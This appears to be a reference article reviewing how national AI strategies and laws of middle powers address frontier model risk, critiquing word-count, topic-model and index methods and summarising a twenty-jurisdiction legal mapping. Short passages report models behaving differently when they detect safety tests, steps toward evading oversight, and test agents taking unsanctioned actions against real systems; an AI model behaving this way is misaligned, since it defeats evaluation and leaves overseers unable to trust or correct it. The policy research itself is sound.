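# How National AI Strategies of Small and Middle Powers Treat Frontier Model Risk

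## National AI strategies, middle powers and frontier model risk

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. Canada issued the first in 2017, and dozens of governments have followed. Over the same period, a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, have built models so capable that many researchers fear they could help terrorists make weapons or escape human control. Other countries would also be affected, but they have no such developer of their own to license or inspect. A strategy is often the only document in which a government sets out its whole view of AI, so the attention it gives these dangers is some indication of how high a priority they are for that government.

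### What a strategy is, and how many there are

Officials tend to use "strategy", "policy" and "governance" interchangeably, but *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for policy makers (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), distinguishes them. A strategy sets out the vision and priorities, a policy turns these into specific rules and programmes, and governance is the system for keeping development and use responsible. In practice, a strategy names the sectors where the country wants AI first and the skills, data and computing power it will need. It usually includes some ethical principles and is usually not binding.

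National AI strategies are written mostly by civil servants in science, digital or planning bodies. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT led the drafting of its strategy. Egypt's cabinet set up a council of officials and independent experts, Nigeria's communications ministry brought more than 120 people together for a four-day workshop, and in India the government think-tank NITI Aayog chose the priority uses. No security agency took the lead in any of these four countries. Governments short of expertise often ask UNESCO, the UN Development Programme or the World Bank for help.

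The World Bank team also sorted the mission and vision statements of 30 strategies into sixteen themes, including ethical development, skills, competitiveness, inclusion and data sovereignty. No theme concerns catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This is weak evidence about the full strategies, which may discuss risks that their short mission statements omit. But the handbook's own examples of AI risk are privacy, bias and job losses, and many governments receive this advice when they begin writing a strategy.

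A fair estimate is that between 75 and 90 national AI strategies existed in 2025, and the total has probably risen since. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya put the number at over 75 as of 2025, citing Stanford University's AI Index. An unsigned web article, *Policies for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), gives 89 without a source. The OECD's database covers AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but its size doesn't indicate the number of strategies because it includes everything from a Turkish exam-marking tool to Canada's new strategy of June 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Stanford HAI cautions that the data show policy intent, not progress.

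According to the same report, "AI sovereignty" is becoming a central principle of national policy. The term refers to a state's effort to control the computing power, data or models it depends on. A strategy can therefore discuss the most advanced models at length only as a problem of dependence, without addressing whether they are dangerous.

A national AI strategy is easy to confuse with hard law, soft law or the mandate of an AI safety institute. Hard law consists of binding rules that an authority can enforce, while soft law consists of guidance, codes and principles. A strategy is generally softer than either because it seldom tells a company to do anything. An AI safety institute's mandate gives one public body the job of studying and testing advanced models, whatever that body's official name (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty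 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that such mandates rarely include the power to act on what the tests find.

Governments keep many of their national security and defence plans secret. Schwab and colleagues left the whole domain out of their study because an outsider cannot tell an unpublished instrument from one that does not exist. The same limit applies to anyone reading national AI strategies, since a government whose strategy never mentions biological weapons may still have people working on that risk elsewhere.

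### Frontier models and two legal thresholds

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many products. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so it can lose that status as more capable models appear. Many general-purpose models are well below the frontier.

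A model acquires dangerous abilities during training and passes them on to every product that uses it. Writers on regulation therefore distinguish the model layer (the model and the people who build it) from the application layer (the products made from it and the people who use them). A rule that hospitals must check their diagnostic software applies to the application layer, while a rule that a developer must find out whether its model can help someone design a pathogen applies to the model layer. The second rule is much harder to impose for a country where no such developer has its headquarters.

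Two laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to help determine whether special rules apply. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does once training has used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may try to rebut this. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model on which others build) trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but outside the Californian definition.

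Both numbers are imperfect proxies for capability. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) observe in the *Government AI Readiness Index*, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen have rivalled Western ones at a fraction of the development cost. To the extent that cheaper development means less computation, a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. The European rule is less exposed to this problem because its underlying test is capability, and exceeding the number only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

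Frontier model risk means severe harm arising from what frontier models can do. The debate is mainly about loss of control, CBRN uplift and large-scale cyberattack. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Schwab and colleagues also include systems that evade human oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. CBRN uplift is help from an AI system that makes it markedly easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Schwab and colleagues assessed whether an instrument addressed general-purpose AI, they treated only loss of control and CBRN uplift as sufficient on their own, reasoning that narrow AI systems do not carry these risks. Bias, privacy breaches, deepfakes and job losses can be grave, but much weaker systems also cause them, so a strategy that covers only those harms does not address frontier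 risk.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define the term by economic and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how a country's diplomats describe it. The Belfer Center at Harvard says middle powers are not a coherent bloc and work through coalitions that change from issue to issue.

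Writers on AI use the term "middle power" more narrowly, but they define it differently from one another. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht uses it for advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI, and suggests the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough proxy. The proxy fits the definition poorly, because it includes Indonesia and South Africa, which few would call advanced economies, and omits Singapore and Switzerland, which clearly are. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the funder Astralis Foundation, stays closer to the wealth criterion. It gives only rich countries as examples, though the list is explicitly open.

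Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still has some leverage over how others deploy models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. They reject wealth as the test because it would exclude countries whose rules matter, such as Kenya and Nigeria, where drafters have proposed some of the strictest duties on developers in the sample. The countries that meet their definition all have to govern models made elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. This criterion is better for a study of frontier risk, because that situation limits what a government can do about the danger far more directly than national income does.

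Schwab and colleagues borrow their cut-off from SB 53. They count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model using at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but neither reaches the threshold on those estimates. One larger training run could change either country's classification.

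The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is based in London. On a literal reading of the headquarters test, Britain might not qualify as a middle power, but Schwab and colleagues include it among their twenty, and Leicht calls it first among equals. The best argument for including it is that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an American company, so the final say over what to train and release lies in California. However, the British government can regulate DeepMind's people and offices in Britain, which the Australian and South Korean governments cannot.

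Following the second approach, "middle power" here means a state or bloc outside the United States and China that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, rule-maker, supplier or diplomatic actor. Britain counts as one, with the reservation just given. A small state, such as Estonia or New Zealand, has little market or diplomatic weight of its own. The distinction is not sharp, since Estonia could not make a large developer change anything alone but does vote on European law.

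### The evidence for the risk, and the disagreement

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, is the broadest scientific assessment. More than 100 independent experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report belongs to a series that began after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and many middle powers have contributed to it.

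Fattahi (2026), in a summary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights findings on biological weapons, cyberattacks and safety testing. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That year, several large developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. In cybersecurity, the UK institute found that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024. Some models could also tell safety tests from ordinary use and behaved differently when tested, which weakens any policy that relies on testing before release.

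None of this shows that a catastrophe is near. Failing to rule out uplift does not demonstrate it, and troubleshooting a protocol on paper does not amount to making a weapon. On loss of control, the report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but noted modest steps towards them, including ways of evading oversight. Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely within several years. A finance ministry could use that range to justify doing nothing or doing a great deal.

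Events since then have made the low end harder to defend. In July 2026 the UK institute and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. An agent that exceeds its instructions during a test is still far from a system nobody can shut down, but the concern is no longer largely theoretical, as it was when most governments wrote their first strategies.

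Experts also disagree about which AI tools pose the greatest biological risk. Fattahi reports that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, that most of those are fully open-source, and that only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. If these tools, which are not frontier models, are the main hazard, rules aimed at frontier developers will miss much of it, and a health ministry may matter more than an AI regulator.

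Another dispute is over what middle powers should fear most. Astralis Foundation expects systems that can automate AI research within a decade, considers human extinction a possible result, and is funding work on that premise. Leicht, who advises the foundation's programme, also thinks governments badly underestimate AI progress, but *The Awareness Gap* is mostly about lost access, lost revenue and dependence on China.

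### Four levels of treatment

The simple scale below is for comparing documents as different as a Kenyan strategy and a European regulation. It was created for this reference and has no official standing, and the sample sentences are invented.

| Level | What it takes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | No mention of loss of control, CBRN uplift or large-scale AI-enabled cyberattack | "We will build trustworthy AI that respects our values and creates jobs in every region." |
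| Named | The text identifies the risk and stops there | "Highly capable models could help criminals make biological weapons." |
| Tasked | A public body receives a job concerning the risk | "The AI Safety Institute will test leading models for biological weapons uplift and report to the minister each year." |
| Duty | Developers must do something about the risk | "No company may release a model above the threshold before testing whether operators can reliably shut it down." |

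General talk of "safe" or "trustworthy" AI counts as silence, because nearly every strategy contains it and it usually refers to bias, privacy or reliability. A promise to legislate counts as a task for the ministry that has to draft the bill, and becomes a duty only when the law is in force, so a strategy alone can hardly ever reach the top level. The scale grades only what is written. A government whose strategy is graded as silent may run a good testing laboratory, and one that gives its institute an impressive task may never fund it.

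## What word counts and country rankings show

Placing a strategy on a scale like this one requires close reading, which is slow when there are 75 to 90 strategies in many languages. Researchers who compare many countries have mostly saved time by counting words, using software to sort texts by topic, or scoring countries against a list of indicators. The results give a fair picture of what governments write about most, which is growth, skills, data, ethics and public services. They show much less about frontier risk, because most of these methods would have missed it even if the strategies had discussed it.

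### Counting words

The simplest method is to measure how often chosen words occur. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) applies it to official AI documents from eleven countries, nine of them outside the United States and China, and to texts from the EU, the African Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO. For each text, the paper calculates what share of all the words each of ten keywords from the scholarly literature makes up: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. The published figures omit Russia, one of the eleven countries. In seven of the remaining ten, "risk" was the most frequent keyword.

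The paper's best-known finding is that a term outside that list, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), appears in none of the national documents. AGI means AI with general cognitive abilities at or above the human level. Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may think existing rules are adequate, or that special laws can wait until someone announces that AGI has arrived. Another possible explanation is that drafters use other words. The EU AI Act doesn't contain the phrase either, so a search for "AGI" would miss the duties it places on developers of models with systemic risk, and its recitals' references to chemical and biological weapons and to problems of control.

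The ten keywords have the opposite problem, since they appear everywhere. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in both Australia's documents and the EU AI Act, even though the Australian documents are a voluntary safety standard and a consultation, neither of which binds developers.

| Text | "Risk" | "Safe" | Binds model developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's documents | 0.885% | 0.681% | No |
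| EU AI Act | 0.885% | 0.198% | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2024 | 0.381% | 0.761% | No |
| Norway's strategy, 2020 | 0.053% | 0.057% | No |

Adding the two columns makes the ranking even more misleading. Australia comes first with 1.57%, followed by the New Delhi declaration, a statement by the member governments of the Global Partnership on AI, with 1.14%. The Act comes third with 1.08%, although it is the only one of the four that legally binds developers.

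Document length also distorts the comparison. All the figures for the New Delhi declaration are multiples of roughly 0.127%, so each occurrence of a word must add that much, and the whole text must be about 790 words long. "Safe" occurs six times, and a seventh occurrence would have added more to the declaration's score than "risk" and "safe" together contribute to Norway's.

The choice of documents matters even more than the choice of words. For the United Kingdom, the appendix lists the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a private member's bill from the House of Lords. It omits the National AI Strategy of 2021, which said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. If Koundouri and colleagues had included it, their main finding about AGI would have been false.

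Other countries' entries are just as mixed. Canada's include an explanatory paper for a bill that the study describes as withdrawn, and India's include an information technology law from 2000. The United States appears only through two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Norway's only entry dates from 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, while Japan's are from 2025. A difference between two rows may therefore reflect the date or type of document and have little to do with national priorities.

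The British figures raise a further doubt, because they probably come from a longer document that the appendix does not list. The lowest figure above zero, 0.002% for "trustworthiness", requires a text of at least 40,000 words, since one occurrence in a shorter text would give a higher percentage. The Action Plan and the bill together are far shorter than that.

### Sorting texts by topic

Topic modelling avoids the problem of choosing keywords in advance. *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the national plans of 54 countries and to 167 documents from ministries, commissions and other public bodies. George Mason University and the Stimson Center, a Washington think-tank, published the report jointly. Its methods section gives the total as 221 texts, but its summary gives 213.

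Their technique, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with different probabilities. The chance of meeting a given word in a given document is then

P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document),

where the sum runs over all the topics. The software looks for the two sets of probabilities that best account for the words in the collection. Nobody tells it what the topics are. Researchers look at the likeliest words in each one and decide what it is about. Since separate runs can give different answers, Singh and colleagues ran the model many times and kept the topics that recurred.

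Singh and colleagues published seven topics for the national plans, each as a list of its ten most likely words. Britain, Canada, Australia, India and Singapore share a topic whose list includes "discussion paper", "deployment", "startup" and "dataset". The list for Germany and Switzerland includes "federal", "mobility" and "SME". Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no common grand strategy, that countries assemble their plans from similar elements, and that many clusters follow region or history. None of the seven lists contains a word for catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The nearest is "cybersecurity", in the topic shared by the United States, China and Japan.

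The plans may still mention these dangers. Suppose that the 54 plans average 20,000 words and that ten of them contain a 150-word paragraph on losing control of AI. Those paragraphs would make up 0.14% of the collection, far too little to form a topic or push a word into any top-ten list, yet ten governments out of 54 would be an important finding. Britain's 2021 strategy is close to a real test. It was the country's official plan when Singh and colleagues gathered their texts, so they almost certainly included it, but its remark about AGI does not appear in the published topics.

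Some of the clusters may also reflect language more than policy. The British spellings "centre" and "programme" help define three of the seven topics. "Axis" is prominent in the Latin American topic because, as the authors explain, translation software rendered the Spanish *ejes* that way. The study came out in August 2023, three months before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so it cannot show whether governments changed their approach afterwards.

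A more recent analysis, *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 2026), does use current texts. Antoine and Chalmers took the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on exact keywords, so two countries can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. They derived two scales from the eight scores. One sets ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, and the other measures how much a text focuses on practical delivery.

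The paper was written to challenge the common idea that every country follows an American, European or Chinese model, and it offers good evidence against that idea. Germany shares a group with Saudi Arabia, the United States with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China with India and Japan. EU members are spread across all four groups.

But safety, security and risk are not among the eight themes. A chapter on models that evade human control would presumably raise a country's score for regulation or ethics, just as a chapter on fair hiring would. Antoine and Chalmers could not have found frontier risk with this design and do not claim to have looked for it. They represent the United States by its 2025 Action Plan and acknowledge that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

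### Scoring countries against a checklist

In principle a checklist can capture a short but important passage, because it records whether a topic is present, not how much space it takes up. The result still depends on what is on the list. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), a Brookings Institution commentary, rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management and the development of skills and research capacity. Another attribute, AI governance, has six components, one of which is "risks". Australia, Poland and Sweden belong to a cluster that covers this component, while Austria, Canada and Japan belong to one that does not.

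The reference to "risks" is the closest the Brookings study comes to frontier model risk. A strategy could meet that criterion by discussing only biased algorithms, and the ratings would not distinguish it from one that discussed engineered pathogens. Canada is the only country rated low on all six attributes. A short plan devoted mainly to funding research would get that result whatever its government thought about the dangers of AI.

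Only one of the rankings has a category for extreme risk. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by Zeng, Lu and colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives 40 countries scores out of 100 based on six "pillars". One pillar is planning for existential risk, which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The other five cover a country's exposure to cyber threats and AI incidents, its safety institutions, its laws and technical frameworks, its research, and its part in international initiatives. The United States came first with 76.0, Britain second with 74.6 and Peru last with 15.8.

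Government planning makes up 60% of this last pillar, and the researchers marked it absent in all 40 countries. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave AI companies for their existential safety strategies. The index lists grades for companies in only three countries: the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The pillar therefore cannot distinguish among the other 37, which include Canada and Peru. Britain's grade is a D for Google DeepMind, which has an American owner.

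The uniform score of zero is the nearest thing to a worldwide count of governments that plan for extreme danger from AI. It is reasonable evidence that no country in the sample had published a dedicated plan for preventing an AI-caused extinction by February 2025, but weak evidence about frontier risk in general. Zeng and colleagues do not explain what would have qualified as a plan or which documents they examined. Their test is also much stricter than checking whether a government has named the risk or given someone the task of addressing it. Britain, for example, scores zero for government planning even though its institute had been operating for more than a year and the index credits it under institutions.

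A high overall rank does not show that a government takes frontier risk seriously either. Most of the laws that count towards it deal with cybersecurity and information security. Saudi Arabia, in eleventh place, gets credit for a law against cybercrime, and Britain for its Online Safety Act. Argentina is thirteenth even though the index records it as joining none of the ten international initiatives surveyed. It probably ranks that high because the researchers counted a security ministry unit that uses AI to fight crime as a national AI safety institution. The main text also mistakenly credits New Zealand with both a safety law and a technical framework. According to the appendix, New Zealand has only the framework, while Singapore has both.

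The list of institutions allows a rough check on Antoine and Chalmers's groups. By early 2025 Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Britain had each set up or designated a body to test AI. The first three are in the group that leans towards ethics and regulation, Japan and Singapore are in the one that stresses the economy and public services, and Britain is in the growth-oriented one. This is weak evidence, because having an institute doesn't show what a country's strategy says, but it gives no reason to think that a country's thematic group predicts its interest in dangerous models.

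### The missing count

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of terms such as "catastrophic", "loss of control" or "superintelligence" across national AI strategies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (October 2026) reviews earlier text analyses of AI policy and mentions no such count. The broadest automated comparison of national strategies in that review covered twelve countries. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), the twelve texts were among the earliest available and leaned towards leadership and innovation. Regional studies do not provide such a count either. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African strategies treat AI safety unevenly and mostly as a near-term matter, and the Arab Monetary Fund (2026) compared Arab strategies using forty terms related to preparedness for AI.

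One suitable method, used by researchers at MIT, is to have a language model score policy documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. The list has separate entries for cyberattacks and weapons, for dangerous capabilities, and for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. This method would pick up the single paragraph that a topic model overlooks, and it would not raise a text's score for repeating the word "safe".

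So far, though, the MIT team has applied the method only to an archive of about 1,000 documents that are mostly American, federal and in English. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the results reflect the priorities of that collection. Security vulnerabilities, robustness, privacy and transparency receive the most attention, and the welfare of AI systems is among the subjects that receive the least. The frontier risks are in neither the top five nor the bottom five. These results can't be applied to Kenya or South Korea.

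Machine reading also introduces errors. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a small trial that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers used the trial to choose their model, and its classifications then placed "governance failure" among the most widely covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later withdrew that result because the model had misinterpreted the category.

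The safest way to study national strategies would be to combine a wide search with human judgement. The search would need many phrases in each original language, because a government can describe loss of control without using those words. A person would then have to read every match, because "catastrophic" may refer to floods that AI could help to predict, and "loss of control" often concerns personal data. The same person could then grade the remaining passages on the four-level scale. On that scale, one instruction to an institute to test models for biological weapons uplift counts for more than fifty uses of "risk". With fewer than a hundred strategies to cover, a small team could probably do this in a few months.

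## A legal mapping of twenty jurisdictions

The study that comes closest to reading these strategies for frontier risk also covers laws, guidelines and bills. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues reviewed 101 official documents from twenty middle-power jurisdictions and recorded what each relevant passage required, of whom, and how firmly. They studied general-purpose AI as a whole, but they also noted which risks each passage named. Their results therefore show how often loss of control and weapons uplift appear in these states' official texts, and whether anyone is required to act on them.

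### How the mapping worked

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom; and Australia and Canada. The team also covered New South Wales, Dubai and Dubai's financial free zone. They chose the jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages the team could read. They scored all but the EU out of ten on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, institutions and involvement in international AI governance. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France without large gaps, so the sample is varied but not necessarily representative.

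For each jurisdiction, a researcher searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same set of terms in the local language or in English. Only the official text counted. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or if it contained an operative provision on a risk specific to general-purpose AI. A provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift was sufficient by itself. The researchers looked for these two risks before asking whether the document was about general-purpose AI, because otherwise they would have rejected a general AI guideline before reaching its one paragraph on shutting systems down.

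Laws and guidance also had to direct someone to do something. Strategies, action plans and white papers were exempt from this requirement because they consist mostly of aspirations.

The team then looked for provisions in four areas, ordered from a model's development to the aftermath of an accident. The first, systemic risk assessment, covers duties to look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause grave harm. The second, evaluation and verification, covers measuring what a model does and checking claims about it. The third covers prohibitions and any arrangements for detecting breaches, and the fourth covers duties to report serious incidents after harm has occurred.

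Each section of a document usually produced one record. Each record gave the wording, the party responsible, the strength of the obligation and the risks named. A researcher could add a risk only if a specific passage mentioned it. Of the 587 records, 382 are provisions and 205 are "confirmed absences".

A confirmed absence means that a researcher completed the search and found nothing in one of the four areas, and that an outside expert who reviewed the results pointed to no further document. Where the search was incomplete, the team wrote "coverage uncertain". This is an improvement on most comparative studies, which can't distinguish a country with no rule from one that nobody examined.

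Most of the 205 absences must refer to single documents that lack a provision, rather than to countries that lack one. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas allow at most 80 national gaps, or 92 with the three subnational units, and the dataset has 78 absences for incident reporting alone. Each absence also concerns an area of governance, not a particular risk, so the dataset does not record whether a country's documents fail to mention loss of control, for example.

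### Similar subjects, little binding law

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, counting EU law for EU members. South Africa has none, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. They include France and Germany, which rely on EU law, and the UAE, whose only binding provisions come from Dubai's financial free zone.

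The 22% figure overstates how much binds the companies that build models. About half of the 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI are binding, and they make up roughly 45 of the 85 binding provisions. They cluster in fields such as child protection and elections, where governments already had laws to extend. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding. Four of those six require testing, and two, in the EU AI Act and South Korea's framework law, apply to the model's developer. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but their findings list the Korean article.

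The other two areas, risk assessment and incident reporting, look much the same. Ten risk-assessment provisions are binding, but only the EU's and South Korea's apply to developers across the economy. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires developers to report serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and someone stopped it before it caused harm, the event would be a near miss, and no jurisdiction in the sample requires near misses to be reported.

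Guidance can put strong pressure on organisations to comply even when it is not legally binding. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but an expert told the team that companies and officials there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the UAE that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. Financial regulators in four countries issued 15 of the 55 non-binding provisions backed by an authority with enforcement powers. This pressure falls mainly on domestic banks, suppliers and public bodies, and hardly at all on AI laboratories in California.

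Behind the similar subjects are very different legal arrangements:

- South Korea has one national AI law with a decree beneath it.
- France and Germany take all their binding rules from the EU and add guidance.
- Britain and Australia spread their provisions over many documents, most of them non-binding.
- Taiwan and the UAE have a few binding rules in particular fields and softer general ones.
- Kenya has a strategy and a bill still in committee.
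- Chile and Nigeria have only bills.

Brazil falls between these types, with a general bill pending and three narrower instruments in force. Of the 144 public bodies named in the documents, four out of five existed before they took on any AI role, which helps explain why most duties apply to organisations those bodies already supervised.

Many of the documents are also vague about which systems they cover. Only 42 of the 101 define general-purpose AI or a similar concept, including just five of the 20 binding ones. Of the 52 definitions in the dataset, 27 use the term "generative AI" and eight use "general-purpose AI". A definition based on producing text or images applies equally to a small image generator and to the most capable model. Only the EU and South Korea use the amount of training compute to help decide which models face extra duties.

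### Where loss of control and weapons appear

The clearest evidence on frontier risk comes from the provisions on risk assessment. Schwab and colleagues don't give the total number of these provisions, but their breakdown by responsible party implies about 63. Of these, 29 refer to cross-cutting risks, 21 to fundamental rights, 21 to cyber risks and 15 to democracy or the manipulation of society. Loss of control and CBRN uplift each appear in 11, or about one in six.

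| Risk | Risk-assessment provisions | Provisions for a closely related test | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 11 | 4 (controllability) | No total published |
| CBRN uplift | 11 | 2 (human uplift) | 1 |
| Cyber | 21 | No total published | 0 on offensive capability |
| Fundamental rights | 21 | No total published | 15 on human rights and justice |

These numbers overlap because a sentence that lists several dangers counts once under each. The 11 provisions on loss of control and the 11 on weapons may be largely the same passages. "Cyber" is also a broad label and does not necessarily mean a large-scale attack. Still, close reading showed that governments outside the United States and China have written about these dangers, and in some cases have told someone to assess them, which the word counts and topic models did not pick up.

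Who must assess the risk, and when, matters more than the total number of provisions. Five of the loss-of-control provisions apply before a model is released, all of them in the EU. Since the EU has only one binding provision on risk assessment, at least four of the five must be in non-binding documents. The most likely source is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the OECD describes as a co-regulatory instrument that turns the AI Act's obligations into specific compliance measures. The Code lists loss of control and CBRN uplift among the systemic risks, but only companies that sign it commit to its procedures. So even in the EU, which has the strongest rules, most of the explicit language on loss of control is outside the law itself.

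Four more of the loss-of-control provisions assign the assessment to a public authority. For CBRN uplift, six provisions apply before release, five from the EU and one from Singapore's voluntary testing framework, while three assign the assessment to authorities. One of the three is a Taiwanese framework of July 2026 that tells government departments to classify AI risks in fifteen domains. Across all risks, Britain accounts for about a third of the provisions under which the state does the assessing. None of these state assessments is tied to the period before release, so the authority is usually assessing a model that people can already use. Fewer than a quarter of all risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

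Tests designed for the most severe dangers are rarer still. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for instance by comparing novices who attempt a laboratory task with and without it. It appears in two of the 136 evaluation provisions, one in the EU Code and one in the British institute's description of its methods. Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system, appears in four, three in a New South Wales framework and one in India's guidelines. These are minimum figures, because a general instruction to do safety testing or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) could cover the same dangers. Most such instructions, however, don't specify what result would count as a failure. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation responsible for the model or system can do the evaluation itself.

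Of the 183 provisions on prohibitions and monitoring, 127 prohibit something. Ninety ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. The distinction matters for frontier risk because a regulator can test for a capability before release, but can detect a banned use or outcome only after someone has misused the system or been harmed. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

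To sort the prohibitions by risk, the team used seven areas that participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, thought needed absolute limits. One of these, autonomous weapons and military escalation, was outside the study. The other six cover about 69 of the 127 prohibitions (54%). Fifteen concern human rights and justice, mostly surveillance. One concerns CBRN uplift, and none concern offensive cyber capability or AI that controls critical infrastructure by itself. That leaves roughly 53 for loss of control and for manipulation, a category that includes children's safety. The paper doesn't divide these further, but reports that nearly three quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions are in Emirati documents. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it starts to apply, and more than half don't mention how anyone would detect a breach.

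The study finds only one CBRN prohibition, but it leaves out laws that don't refer to AI. A criminal law against making biological weapons applies whatever tools the offender uses, so using AI to make one can be illegal even without an AI-specific ban. The other states lack a rule aimed at the model itself, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help.

### One risk, four wordings

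Loss of control takes four forms in the documents. These differ in substance as well as wording, because each text addresses different people at a different moment.

| Text | What it asks for | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UAE ethics guidelines, 2022 | AI should be unable to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously | Developers and operators, as advice |
| New South Wales framework, 2026 | Limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch | The state's own agencies |
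| India's guidelines, 2025 | Human approval for critical autonomous actions | Industry and regulators, as guidance |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Developers that have signed |

The Emirati wording sounds the most absolute but probably has the least effect. The UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022) is non-binding and applies only to systems that make or inform significant decisions. The points beneath the sentence cover manipulation, autonomous weapons, safety standards and impartiality, but not systems that resist correction. A chatbot that lies to a customer would violate the guideline even if it remained under human control. A neighbouring guideline is closer to the usual meaning of loss of control, because it calls for systems to remain controllable "to the extent permitted by technology" and for designated people to be able to override them.

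The same sentence appears in Dubai's own AI principles, reproduced in *Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates* by U4SSC, a United Nations initiative on smart cities. Schwab and colleagues mapped Dubai separately. If they included those principles, repeated text may account for some of the Emirates' large share of loss-of-control prohibitions.

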